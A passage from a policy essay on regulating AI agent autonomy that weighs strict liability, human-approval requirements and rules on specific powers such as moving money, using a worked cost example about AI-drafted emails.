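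Aguirre's liability proposal avoids some of these problems. He wants strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. A court would not need to decide whether the agency was in the model or in the code.

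Suppose checking emails costs the sales manager's firm $500 a week, and unchecked emails carry a 1 in 1,000 weekly chance of a $1 million claim. The expected cost of not checking is $1,000 a week, so checking is worthwhile. But if the firm has only $200,000, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost is only $200 a week and it would rather stop checking. If the model's provider is liable for the remaining $800,000, its expected cost from this one customer is $800 a week, so it has a reason to require approval in its contract and to close the accounts of customers who ignore the requirement.

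The developer of an open-weight model would bear the same liability without that power, and might decide not to publish the model. People who want to keep AI from being used in agents may welcome that result. But it would also deprive researchers, including those who study how to make models less agentic, of models they can examine and retrain.

### The case for and against such rules

The best argument for legal rules on autonomy is that the company that decides whether to lift a voluntary limit also benefits from lifting it. OpenAI decided for itself when its September conditions were met, in a competitive market that rewards agents. A law could require an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs first, and could hold rivals to the same delay. Rules for deployed systems can also cover agents built from harmless predictors, which requirements for the predictor's training cannot do.

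One objection is that autonomy is too common to restrict in general. Software that blocks network attacks, for instance, has to act before a person could approve it. Aguirre's answer is to restrict autonomy only when it is combined with generality and intelligence, which would exempt such software. This works for today's narrow programs, but it works less well if network defense comes to require a general model that can act at once, because the rule would restrict defenders while attackers who download a model would ignore it.

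A second objection is that requiring human approval, the usual alternative to autonomy, would catch fewer bad emails than lawmakers hoped. The manager needs six minutes to check an email properly, but if a law makes her approve all 200 in ten hours, she has three minutes for each. She will also read less as the drafts become more reliable. The rule would still have some value because it would make a named person responsible.

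Rules about particular powers look more workable than a general limit on autonomy. A law could require approval before software moves more than a certain sum of money, runs code on someone else's computer or contacts large numbers of people. An inspector could check compliance against bank records and server logs without having to define an agent. But the inspector would miss a manager who approves whatever the program suggests, because her records would show a human decision for every email.
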